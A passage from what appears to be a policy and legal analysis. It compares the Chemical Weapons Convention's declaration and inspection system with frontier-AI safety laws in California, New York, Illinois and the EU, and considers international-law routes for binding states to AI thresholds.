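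The last row of the table covers factories that make no listed chemical. The UK government's guidance on inspections (2016) says these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities", that is, because of what they could make.

### One plant's obligations

Suppose a dye factory uses thiodiglycol, an industrial solvent listed in Schedule 2 because it is also a precursor of mustard gas. In its first year the factory uses 800 kg, which is below the one-tonne threshold, so it has nothing to declare.

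The company plans to use 4 tonnes in the second year, so it now has to inform its government. The government must send the plan to the OPCW at least sixty days before the year begins and the actual figures within ninety days of its end. The declaration gives the owner, the exact location, the plant's capacity for the chemical and the purpose of the work. Inspectors still have no right to make routine visits.

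In the third year, the factory uses 12 tonnes and exceeds the 10-tonne threshold for inspection. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), tells companies above this threshold to expect an initial inspection within a year of their first declaration. The OPCW must give at least 48 hours' notice. Its inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours, unless both sides agree to extend the visit, and may come no more than twice a year.

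Inspectors at the plant compare its records with the declaration and look at the storage areas, the pipes and the outside of the reaction vessels. They also take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. They want to know whether the plant really used the 12 tonnes it declared, whether any of it went elsewhere and, above all, whether anyone there is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

If the works cuts back to 500 kg in its fourth year, it remains open to inspection for three years, because the limits apply to the amount in any of the previous three calendar years as well as in the coming one.

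Inspections of Schedule 3 plants are lighter. The OPCW gives five days' notice and stays for one day. It chooses sites at random, with some weighting for risk and a fair geographical spread.

### How the duty reaches the company

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds private companies through national law. Article VII requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids to states, including through criminal law. The state must also extend that criminal law to its own nationals abroad, but this clause mentions only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If a company does the forbidden work through a foreign factory, the country where the factory is located is therefore mainly responsible for stopping it.

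Each state must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. In practice, this office collects companies' declarations and arranges inspectors' visits. If a dye works refuses to let inspectors in, the state is in breach of its duty to give access, so the state needs a law that lets it open the site to them.

The drafters also gave companies a reason to want their government inside the treaty. Members may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties. Since April 2000, the treaty has also barred them from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. Before a company exports Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, its government must obtain a certificate in which the receiving state names the end users and promises peaceful use and no resale. A chemical company in a country that stays out therefore loses suppliers and customers. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the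 only UN members still outside the treaty.

### What the industry did before 1993

In the 1960s, American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons in war, and wanted more money for chemical warfare research. But by 1990, firms were refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for its new nerve-gas shells, and their trade association was helping diplomats write the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

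Reputation seems to explain much of this reversal. Veterans had sued the makers of Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and in 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Military sales were also a tiny part of the industry's business. Supporting the treaty meant some paperwork and inspections for companies, and it let them distance themselves from poison gas.

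Chemical companies worried more about inspections than about the ban itself. An inspector who sees which ingredients go into a vessel, at what temperature and in what order, may learn a process that took years to develop. Governments therefore held trial inspections at working plants, including one in the United States in early 1989, to find out whether outsiders could confirm what a factory was making without learning how it was made.

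In September 1989, the Australian government brought officials and chemical manufacturers together in Canberra. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons, with delegates from 70 governments present. (*The Australia Group at 40*, a later Australian account in Pearls and Irritations, counts 66 countries.) Until then, the major producers had been divided over inspections. Manufacturers from developing countries were the last to agree, because they feared a ban would hold back their economies. Libya and Syria boycotted the meeting.

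The final treaty reflects the companies' concerns. Inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that will do the job, and an entire annex deals with confidential information. Makers of Schedule 3 chemicals report their output in broad bands, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so a rival who saw the figures would learn little. DFAT's *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, a foreign ministry account of the early years, reports that every inspection there had gone smoothly, with commercial secrets protected. The government was assessing its own work, but if companies had lost secrets on a large scale, they would have had good reason to complain.

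The chemical industry's support may have helped the treaty succeed. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence think tank, calls the backing of industry and civil society "critical to many countries' CWC ratification". The timing is also consistent with this, since states finished the treaty three years after the Canberra conference. But the Cold War ended around the same time, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks, and the 1991 Gulf War raised fears of Iraq's chemical weapons. Any of these might have brought about a ban on stockpiles even without the industry's support.

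The case for industry's influence is stronger with the factory inspections. Diplomats could not have written workable rules for plants they did not understand, and a hostile industry could have blocked the treaty in national parliaments. The United States ratified only four days before the treaty took effect, after a hard Senate fight. Chemical manufacturers argued for ratification, saying among other things that staying out would expose American exporters to the treaty's trade limits.

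### Adding the Novichok agents

In March 2018, somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. That June, in a nearby town, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same type of poison, and she died nine days later. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

The attack was illegal under the general purpose criterion, but the Novichok agents were not on any of the schedules, so no one had to declare making them. Costanzi and Koblentz explain that Western governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and alerting others to a new class of weapon.

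Amending the treaty's articles is very difficult. A majority of all parties must vote in favour, a single vote against defeats the proposal, and every state that voted yes must then ratify it. Changing the schedules is easier. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, and the Executive Council of 41 member states makes a recommendation within ninety days. If the Council is in favour and no state objects in the next ninety days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it. Even an unopposed proposal can therefore take about a year. If any state objects, the annual conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

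According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents on 16 October 2018, and the Council recommended the proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia had meanwhile made its own five-part proposal, which included some nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The Council did not recommend it because members disagreed over whether the chemicals in the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1. In April, Russia objected to the Western proposal, which sent both proposals to the conference.

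Russia then suggested merging the two texts, but the Western sponsors refused. In September, Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal. The conference approved both texts by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the OPCW (2019) gave 7 June 2020 as their effective date.

This was the first change to the schedules since the treaty was written, and it took nearly twenty months, long enough for an AI developer to release several generations of models. It also left gaps. Costanzi and Koblentz note that another Novichok family is still unlisted, and that Russia would not have to declare the institute where Soviet chemists developed the agents if it demolished the buildings before June 2020. But Russia, which was accused of using the poison, could only delay its listing, not veto it, and eventually voted with everyone else.

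The parties had also made a much smaller correction in 1999. Schedule 1 includes saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need for medical tests, and the treaty required thirty days' notice before any shipment to another country. The parties waived the waiting period for medical shipments of 5 milligrams or less, so the sender now only has to give notice by the time of shipment.

### Where the system is weak

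The treaty's most far-reaching provision is the challenge inspection. Any party can demand an inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW has to give the suspected state only twelve hours' notice before its team arrives in the country. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours of receiving the request.

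No state is known to have used this power. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic act, and it can backfire, because a government that has moved the evidence in time will get a clean report to use against its accusers. The power might still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure that, and after nearly thirty years of disuse it has become harder to use for the first time.

Routine inspections are also limited. The annual limit for a state's Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants combined is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 60 sites would get six inspections a year, while one with 1,000 would get 20, so inspectors would need fifty years to see them all.

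The quantities in the table are also better suited to controlling military arsenals than to preventing small attacks. An arsenal takes tonnes of material and a factory to make it, while the perfume bottle in Amesbury held a tiny fraction of any of those amounts. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo sect killed over a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with sarin it had made itself. The treaty deals with such attackers mainly through the criminal laws that Article VII requires, because they won't declare their chemicals.

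Enforcement is weaker still when the offender is a government. OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine after the country joined the treaty in 2013. In 2021, the conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. It can recommend collective measures and take a grave case to the UN Security Council, but it cannot expel a member or impose sanctions itself. Members split even over the decision to let the OPCW name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute, describes "high levels of institutional stress" at the organisation in 2019 as a result.

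### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW began working on AI fairly early. In October 2024, it held a conference with Morocco in Rabat on the risks and uses of AI for the Convention (OPCW, 2025). An expert working group started work on 1 January 2025. The European Union and the United States helped pay for it, and China hosted one of its meetings in Shanghai.

The group published its findings in March as the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It concluded that AI tools are speeding up the search for ways to make a given molecule and can predict how toxic a new one will be. If misused, they could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison, including one not listed in the convention's schedules. The general purpose criterion would still prohibit such a poison as a weapon, but nobody would have to declare making it.

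The group's concern about automated laboratories bears more directly on inspections. Customers can increasingly run experiments remotely, with machines doing work that once took a skilled chemist. The group warns that this could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme. An inspector who can recognise a suspicious factory may not recognise a suspicious series of orders to a commercial laboratory. The experts want the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with member states.

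Much of the report, however, is about how the OPCW could use AI to process declarations, spot anomalies in them, plan missions and train inspectors. For AI developers, it recommends monitoring and "systematic engagement". It could hardly have recommended more under the current rules. The treaty gives inspectors routine access to chemical sites above the limits in the table, and a company that trains language models does not run such a site. A challenge inspection could in theory take place anywhere, but only to resolve a suspicion that a state has broken the treaty.

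The OPCW therefore has no power over AI developers. Sofi proposes that governments require developers to submit their model tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to an outside body with the expertise to judge them and permanent channels to organisations such as the OPCW. He adds that companies have focused on engineered pandemics and rarely publish whether their models could help with a chemical attack. States could agree to give the OPCW such a role. Whether the Convention already requires states to control what AI models reveal about chemical weapons is a separate legal question.

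### What an AI agreement could borrow

Applied to AI, the general purpose criterion would prohibit building or using any model, including future ones, to make weapons of mass destruction. But it would miss the main problem that safety thresholds address, which is that a model could help a stranger make a nerve agent even if its developer's intentions are entirely peaceful. Under the Convention, what matters is the purpose of whoever holds the chemical. With AI, the developer holds the model but millions of other people decide what to use it for, and the developer often can't tell whether a user is a student or someone planning to poison people.

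The convention's system of national authorities would transfer more easily to AI. A developer could report to an office in its own country, and that office would answer to an international body. The office could protect trade secrets under rules that companies already know. There are so few frontier developers that inspectors could also visit each one every year.

The schedules have no real equivalent for AI models. Sarin's properties don't change, but a model's abilities depend on who is using it, which tools they connect to it and how they have retrained it since its release. Quantities also mean little, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. The closest equivalent to tonnage is the computing power used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

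The rule for unscheduled plants is more promising. It requires a factory to declare itself if its equipment could easily be switched to making more dangerous chemicals, even if no one has shown that this has happened. An AI agreement could treat large training sites or highly capable models in the same way. It could also copy the Schedule 2 rules, which set the threshold for inspection at ten times the threshold for declaration. That gap gives early warning, much as the test ban's monitoring rules did.

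The chemical industry's cooperation may be the hardest part to reproduce for AI. Chemical companies gave up a product that earned them almost nothing and kept everything else they sold, but a limit on AI capabilities could restrict developers' most valuable product. Chemical manufacturers from rival countries also jointly backed the early conclusion of the treaty at Canberra, knowing it would bring inspectors into their plants, while the AI companies at Seoul promised only to write their own thresholds.

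## Making developers answerable under national law

A treaty on AI would normally apply to companies through each state's own law, as the chemical weapons ban did to factories. A government without legal authority over its developers cannot keep its promises to other governments, so national law is the first step.

Lawmakers have tried two methods. Three American states require developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it. In the European Union, the law itself requires developers to control risk and leaves the details to a code of practice.

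### California

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The law's heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller firm with an equally powerful model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but does not need a framework.

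A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how the company sets and tests its thresholds, what mitigations follow, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The thresholds must concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

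The law sets no capability threshold of its own. Each company decides in its framework how much help with a pathogen is too much and whether a model that gives that much help can be released, and the law then holds the company to those decisions.

With each new model, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that causes injury. Staff who work on these risks can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law, and the company may not punish them for it.

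A developer that departs from its own framework commits a civil violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. The same penalty applies to a materially misleading statement about compliance, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Treaty drafters could use this requirement. If governments agreed on a common threshold, a California developer would have to explain how it handles that threshold, although the law wouldn't clearly oblige the company to adopt it.

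### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, so the two laws cover the same models and the same ten subjects. The differences are small but mostly make New York's law stricter. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation.

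New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services by filing a statement of their owners and contacts. The office can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the third state law built on the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is an outside audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification.

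The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Breaking its own framework or skipping the audit can cost the developer $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

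The Illinois law also has a clause that an international agreement could copy. It lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state has designated that standard as equivalent and it requires equally strict audits. California and New York have a similar clause, but only for incident reports. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let a developer meet one of its duties by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements.

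### The European Union's duty and code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

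The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) requires developers of such models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. These duties have applied since August 2025, regardless of what a company has promised.

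Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing or mitigation is enough, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter call the code a "voluntary tool" for meeting the legal duty. Companies may rely on the code until the EU publishes a formal standard. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

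A signatory to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must write a framework much like those the American laws require, but the code prescribes more of its contents. The company must divide each risk into tiers, explain which levels it considers acceptable and why, and describe the mitigations each tier would require. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code, companies must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

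CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the risk tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and be set before the company assesses the model against them. A company should release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. A METR template gives an example of an unacceptable tier, in which a model can carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication by itself.

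Each signatory still chooses how much risk it will accept, so two companies could set different tiers for the same danger. But a signatory has to justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give that office an unredacted copy of the framework. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission can therefore argue that a company whose tiers are too lax has failed in its legal duty even if it followed its own framework exactly, an argument that California's Attorney General cannot make.

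### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order mitigations, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

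In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool of choice and says it may use its new powers where these are not enough. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the Commission's AI Office has begun using those powers, sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that such a request is not a finding that anyone has broken the law. Refusing one is itself punishable, however, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

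The AI Office may not have enough people to judge the answers. It can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The White House accord

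The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures resemble what Illinois requires. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

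Two federal steps followed within a week, but neither gave developers a new legal duty. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which might include false claims about safety, but an investigation does not establish that any developer broke the law. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

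The division of powers in the US makes a treaty harder to plan. California, New York and Illinois can fine developers, but the Constitution bars states from making treaties. The federal government can make treaties but has only an unenforceable accord with the companies. Congress could also override the state laws, and California's expressly gives way to federal law where the two conflict. The EU has less of this problem because it can conclude international agreements and already has a binding law for the same models.

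### Raising a threshold just before a release

The laws differ most clearly when a developer changes its safety framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that gives novices substantial help in making a known pathogen unless certain filters are in place. Its new model gives that help, and the filters aren't ready. The company plans to launch on Monday 1 March 2027. On Friday 26 February, its board raises the threshold to cover only models that help experts make new pathogens, and the launch goes ahead.

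| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for signatories to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Notice of a changed framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Published with reasons within 30 days | Sent to the AI Office within five business days, with a log of changes and reasons |
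| Who must approve the change | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The change appears lawful in California. The company has until 28 March, four weeks after the public started using the model, to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. The law doesn't require those reasons to be good. If the company had launched the model on Monday and changed the framework on Wednesday, it would have broken its own rules and risked a fine.

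The Attorney General would have some grounds to object. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments at launch. If it claimed to have followed its framework while its website still showed the old version, that claim could be misleading. The Attorney General could also argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes a new one, though the wording does not settle whether it does.

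New York's law would give the same result, unless the new office makes a rule requiring earlier notice. If the same thing happened in 2028, Illinois's law would also involve an auditor, who would see the unredacted documents and could describe the sequence of events in a public report, perhaps months after the launch. But if the company published the change and its reasons on time, it may not have deviated from anything.

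The EU code makes the manoeuvre harder. A signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The wording leaves open whether that rule covers a late amendment, but if it does, the company could not launch in the EU before 12 March. Either way, it would have to send the new version to the AI Office by 5 March. The code lets companies update their frameworks, so CSET goes too far in saying that fixed tiers stop them from adjusting their tolerance before a release. But the code permits updates to keep a framework current and at least state of the art, and a company would struggle to describe this change that way.

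More importantly, changing the threshold would not change the company's duty under Article 55. The Commission could test the model, order the missing filters or restrict sales, whichever threshold the framework contained. It would probably have to act after the launch, and it might not act quickly.

American law lets developers weaken some safety commitments. These statutes require only that a company do so publicly and give reasons, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge.

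### Do these laws reward vague promises?

If a company promises to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a named virology test and then releases one, an attorney general has a specific breach to prove in court. A case against a competitor that promises only to take appropriate measures if it judges the risk to be significant would probably fail. If the law punishes only broken promises, a careful lawyer will therefore advise the first company to make its promise equally vague.

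These laws cannot be the only cause of vague wording, because it predates them. Before California acted, Ayobami's policy paper *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Meta's framework for relying on terms such as "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable". Anthropic's case is also weak evidence of the laws' effect. The company dropped its pledge less than eight weeks after the California law took effect, but it blamed its competitors.

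A frontier developer with billions in revenue is unlikely to weaken its safety framework to avoid a $1 million fine, though it might do so to avoid a lawsuit and the publicity. If legislators raise the fine to make companies keep their commitments, they will also give companies a stronger reason to commit to less.

One reply is that the law can prescribe minimum content. California does this only weakly, because companies must address ten subjects but can describe their approach to each in general terms. New York's "in detail" requirement is better, but a court or regulator will have to decide how much detail is enough. The EU code goes furthest because it requires tiers to be measurable, though a company can still set a clear tier too high.

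An Illinois auditor's main task is to check whether a company complies with its own framework, and a vague framework is the easiest kind to comply with. Supporters of audits can answer that an outsider will expose empty language. The auditor can recommend improvements and criticise weak internal controls in a report that the company must publish, which may embarrass it. But the auditor has less to check against than a financial auditor, who can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules that the company didn't write. The Illinois law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist yet for dangerous AI capabilities.

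Ayobami wants regulators, rather than companies, to define each risk level through concrete examples of what a model can do, and to fix in advance what a developer must do at that level. Developers could then no longer say they "may pause". His example is American banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks invented the bad scenarios they tested themselves against. Afterwards, the Federal Reserve supplied the scenarios, and the banks ran them using their own models of their business. AI developers could likewise keep their own testing methods but all apply the same thresholds.

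A regulator could also approve each framework, and each change to it, before it takes effect. This would prevent last-minute rewrites, and it is the most direct remedy for vague drafting because an official could send the document back. None of the four laws requires such approval. The regulator would need staff who understand the tests as well as the companies do, which the AI Office may not have. Approval could also delay changes that make a framework stricter, unless the law let those take effect at once. An official who has approved a weak framework may also be reluctant to admit the mistake.

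The objection is therefore serious for the three American laws, because most of what the state can enforce under them is what the company itself has written. It is much weaker in the EU, where a vague framework can leave a company worse off, because the company still has a legal duty and has little evidence of meeting it. American legislators could get much of the same benefit by adding a short general duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, with the framework as evidence of how the company does so. Courts and regulators would then have to decide what "acceptably low" means, and companies would complain, with some reason, that they could not know this in advance.

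## Choosing the legal route from national rules to a treaty

National law makes a developer answer to its own government. If that government repeals the law or stops enforcing it, other governments usually have no legal grounds to object. Drafters can create those grounds in seven main ways, and can combine several of them. These routes differ in how firmly they bind a state, how quickly anyone can change the threshold, and whether they affect countries that would rather stay out.

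### Why a company's promise is not a treaty obligation

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. International organisations can also make treaties, but companies cannot, even when their promises are precise.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, applied this principle in 1952. Iran had nationalised the business of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, and Britain argued that the company's 1933 concession from Iran was also a treaty between the two governments. The court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. A developer's safety framework is even less like a treaty, because Iran had signed the concession and no government signs a framework.

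A company's statement doesn't normally count as a statement by its home state. International law attributes private conduct to a state only in special cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions or the government adopts the conduct as its own. Adoption is the useful exception for AI, because a government can make the commitment its own by formally promising other states that it will hold its developers to their published thresholds.

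### When a government's own declaration binds it

A state can take on a legal obligation without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 tests would be France's last in the atmosphere. The International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound. They were binding even though no other state had accepted them or given anything in return.

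The International Court of Justice (ICJ) does not treat every remark by a president as legally binding. Mali's president told an interviewer that his government would comply with a commission's decision on a disputed border even if the line ran through Mali's capital. In 1986 the ICJ found that he had not meant to create a legal obligation.

A binding declaration on AI would have to be specific and come from someone who can speak for the state abroad, normally the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. For example, an American president could bind the United States by declaring, as an explicit legal commitment, that it will not let any developer release a model above a defined threshold until a named agency has approved its mitigations. The Seoul ministers' "plan to collaborate" on thresholds is too vague to bind their countries.

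Courts interpret such declarations narrowly, and a government may withdraw one unless doing so would be arbitrary, for example because other states have relied on it. Declarations are also hard to enforce, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. A declaration therefore suits a government that wants to move first and hopes its rivals will make matching declarations.

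### Reading existing duties as already covering AI

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' warnings about AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers who clarified how existing law covers cyber operations because official talks had stalled. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that more than 100 experts signed each of the group's statements and that the group plans to address AI too. The statements are not legally binding, but governments and judges can draw on them.

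A lawyer who wants to show that existing law already requires states to act on a dangerous model needs five premises:

1. States must try to prevent people on their territory from making weapons of mass destruction or seriously harming other countries.
2. This duty applies whatever technology those people use.
3. A particular AI model could give them substantial help.
4. The government knows this, or should know it.
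5. The government could reduce the danger by reasonable means.

If all five hold, a government that does nothing is failing in a duty it already has.

The duty to prevent has several sources. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention must take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons on their territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone, in any way, do what it bans, and its Article VII extends the prohibitions to people and companies. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also binds countries outside those treaties. It requires all countries to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw helping with such attempts, and to control "related materials".

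The resolution's definition of "related materials" includes technology that is on a country's own control list and could be used to design or make these weapons. A government therefore has a good argument that the resolution covers a dangerous model's weights if it has put them on its list. If it hasn't, it can argue that the resolution doesn't cover them, unless some other treaty or export arrangement does.

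The weapons rules also fit developers poorly, because they mainly cover people who make weapons or knowingly help make them. The word "prevent" in the Biological Weapons Convention best addresses this problem, because a state can fail to prevent a weapon that neither it nor the developer wanted anyone to build.

For other dangers, such as cyberattacks, the argument depends on due diligence, a state's general duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, regardless of who had laid them. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

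Applying old rules to new technology is fairly uncontroversial. The legal website Just Security calls this "evolutionary interpretation" and notes that the ICJ has applied the law on the use of force to all weapons, whatever their technology. But it says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care over AI agents developed on their territory. The qualification is necessary because Britain and Israel, among others, have questioned whether this duty of care, known as due diligence, is binding even for cyber operations, which diplomats have discussed for far longer.

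#### Does a company's finding put its government on notice?

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, which crosses a threshold in the company's own framework. The government may not know of the danger, depending on who has seen the test result.

If the company keeps it secret, the government probably does not know. A private company's knowledge isn't automatically the state's, and in the Corfu Channel case the ICJ refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory. But it found that Albania must have known about the mines, because nobody could have laid them unnoticed so close to a watched coast.

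The argument is much stronger if the company reports the result to a public body. International law treats regional agencies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, as part of the nation state, so the United States could not easily claim ignorance because only officials in Sacramento had been told. If the company publishes the result, its government would struggle to deny that it should have known.

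A test result shows what a model can do, not who will misuse it or when. A company may also apply mitigations because it cannot rule out a capability, even if it has not shown that the model has it. A published finding therefore seems enough to require a government to investigate and check the mitigations, but it is weaker support for a duty to stop the release.

A 2007 ICJ judgment against Serbia gives this argument some support. The court held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then do what it reasonably can, even if it might not succeed. However, the court was interpreting the Genocide Convention and said it was not setting a general rule for every duty of prevention.

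Treating test results as notice could also discourage governments from asking for them. The "should have known" standard gives governments less reason to avoid asking, but a company could still avoid producing unfavorable evidence by testing less, so national law would have to require the tests.

#### What enforcement looks like

Under a duty of due diligence, no institution sets or revises a threshold. The care a state must take rises with the danger and with what people know about it. A state in breach must stop the breach and repair the damage, but another state can sue it only in a court that has jurisdiction.

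The best precedent involves a private smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. The United States and Canada agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal held Canada responsible and awarded damages. In 1941 the tribunal also turned a general duty into numerical limits that the company had to follow, by capping how much sulphur the smelter could emit per hour.

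The final decision came fourteen years after the United States took up the complaint, even though anyone could inspect the damage from the smelter and both governments had agreed to arbitrate. For AI, due diligence is more useful for persuading a government to act than for making it pay for harm afterwards.

### A new treaty duty to regulate developers

States could instead agree in a treaty to pass and enforce laws on AI developers. The treaty would set out what each law must forbid or require.

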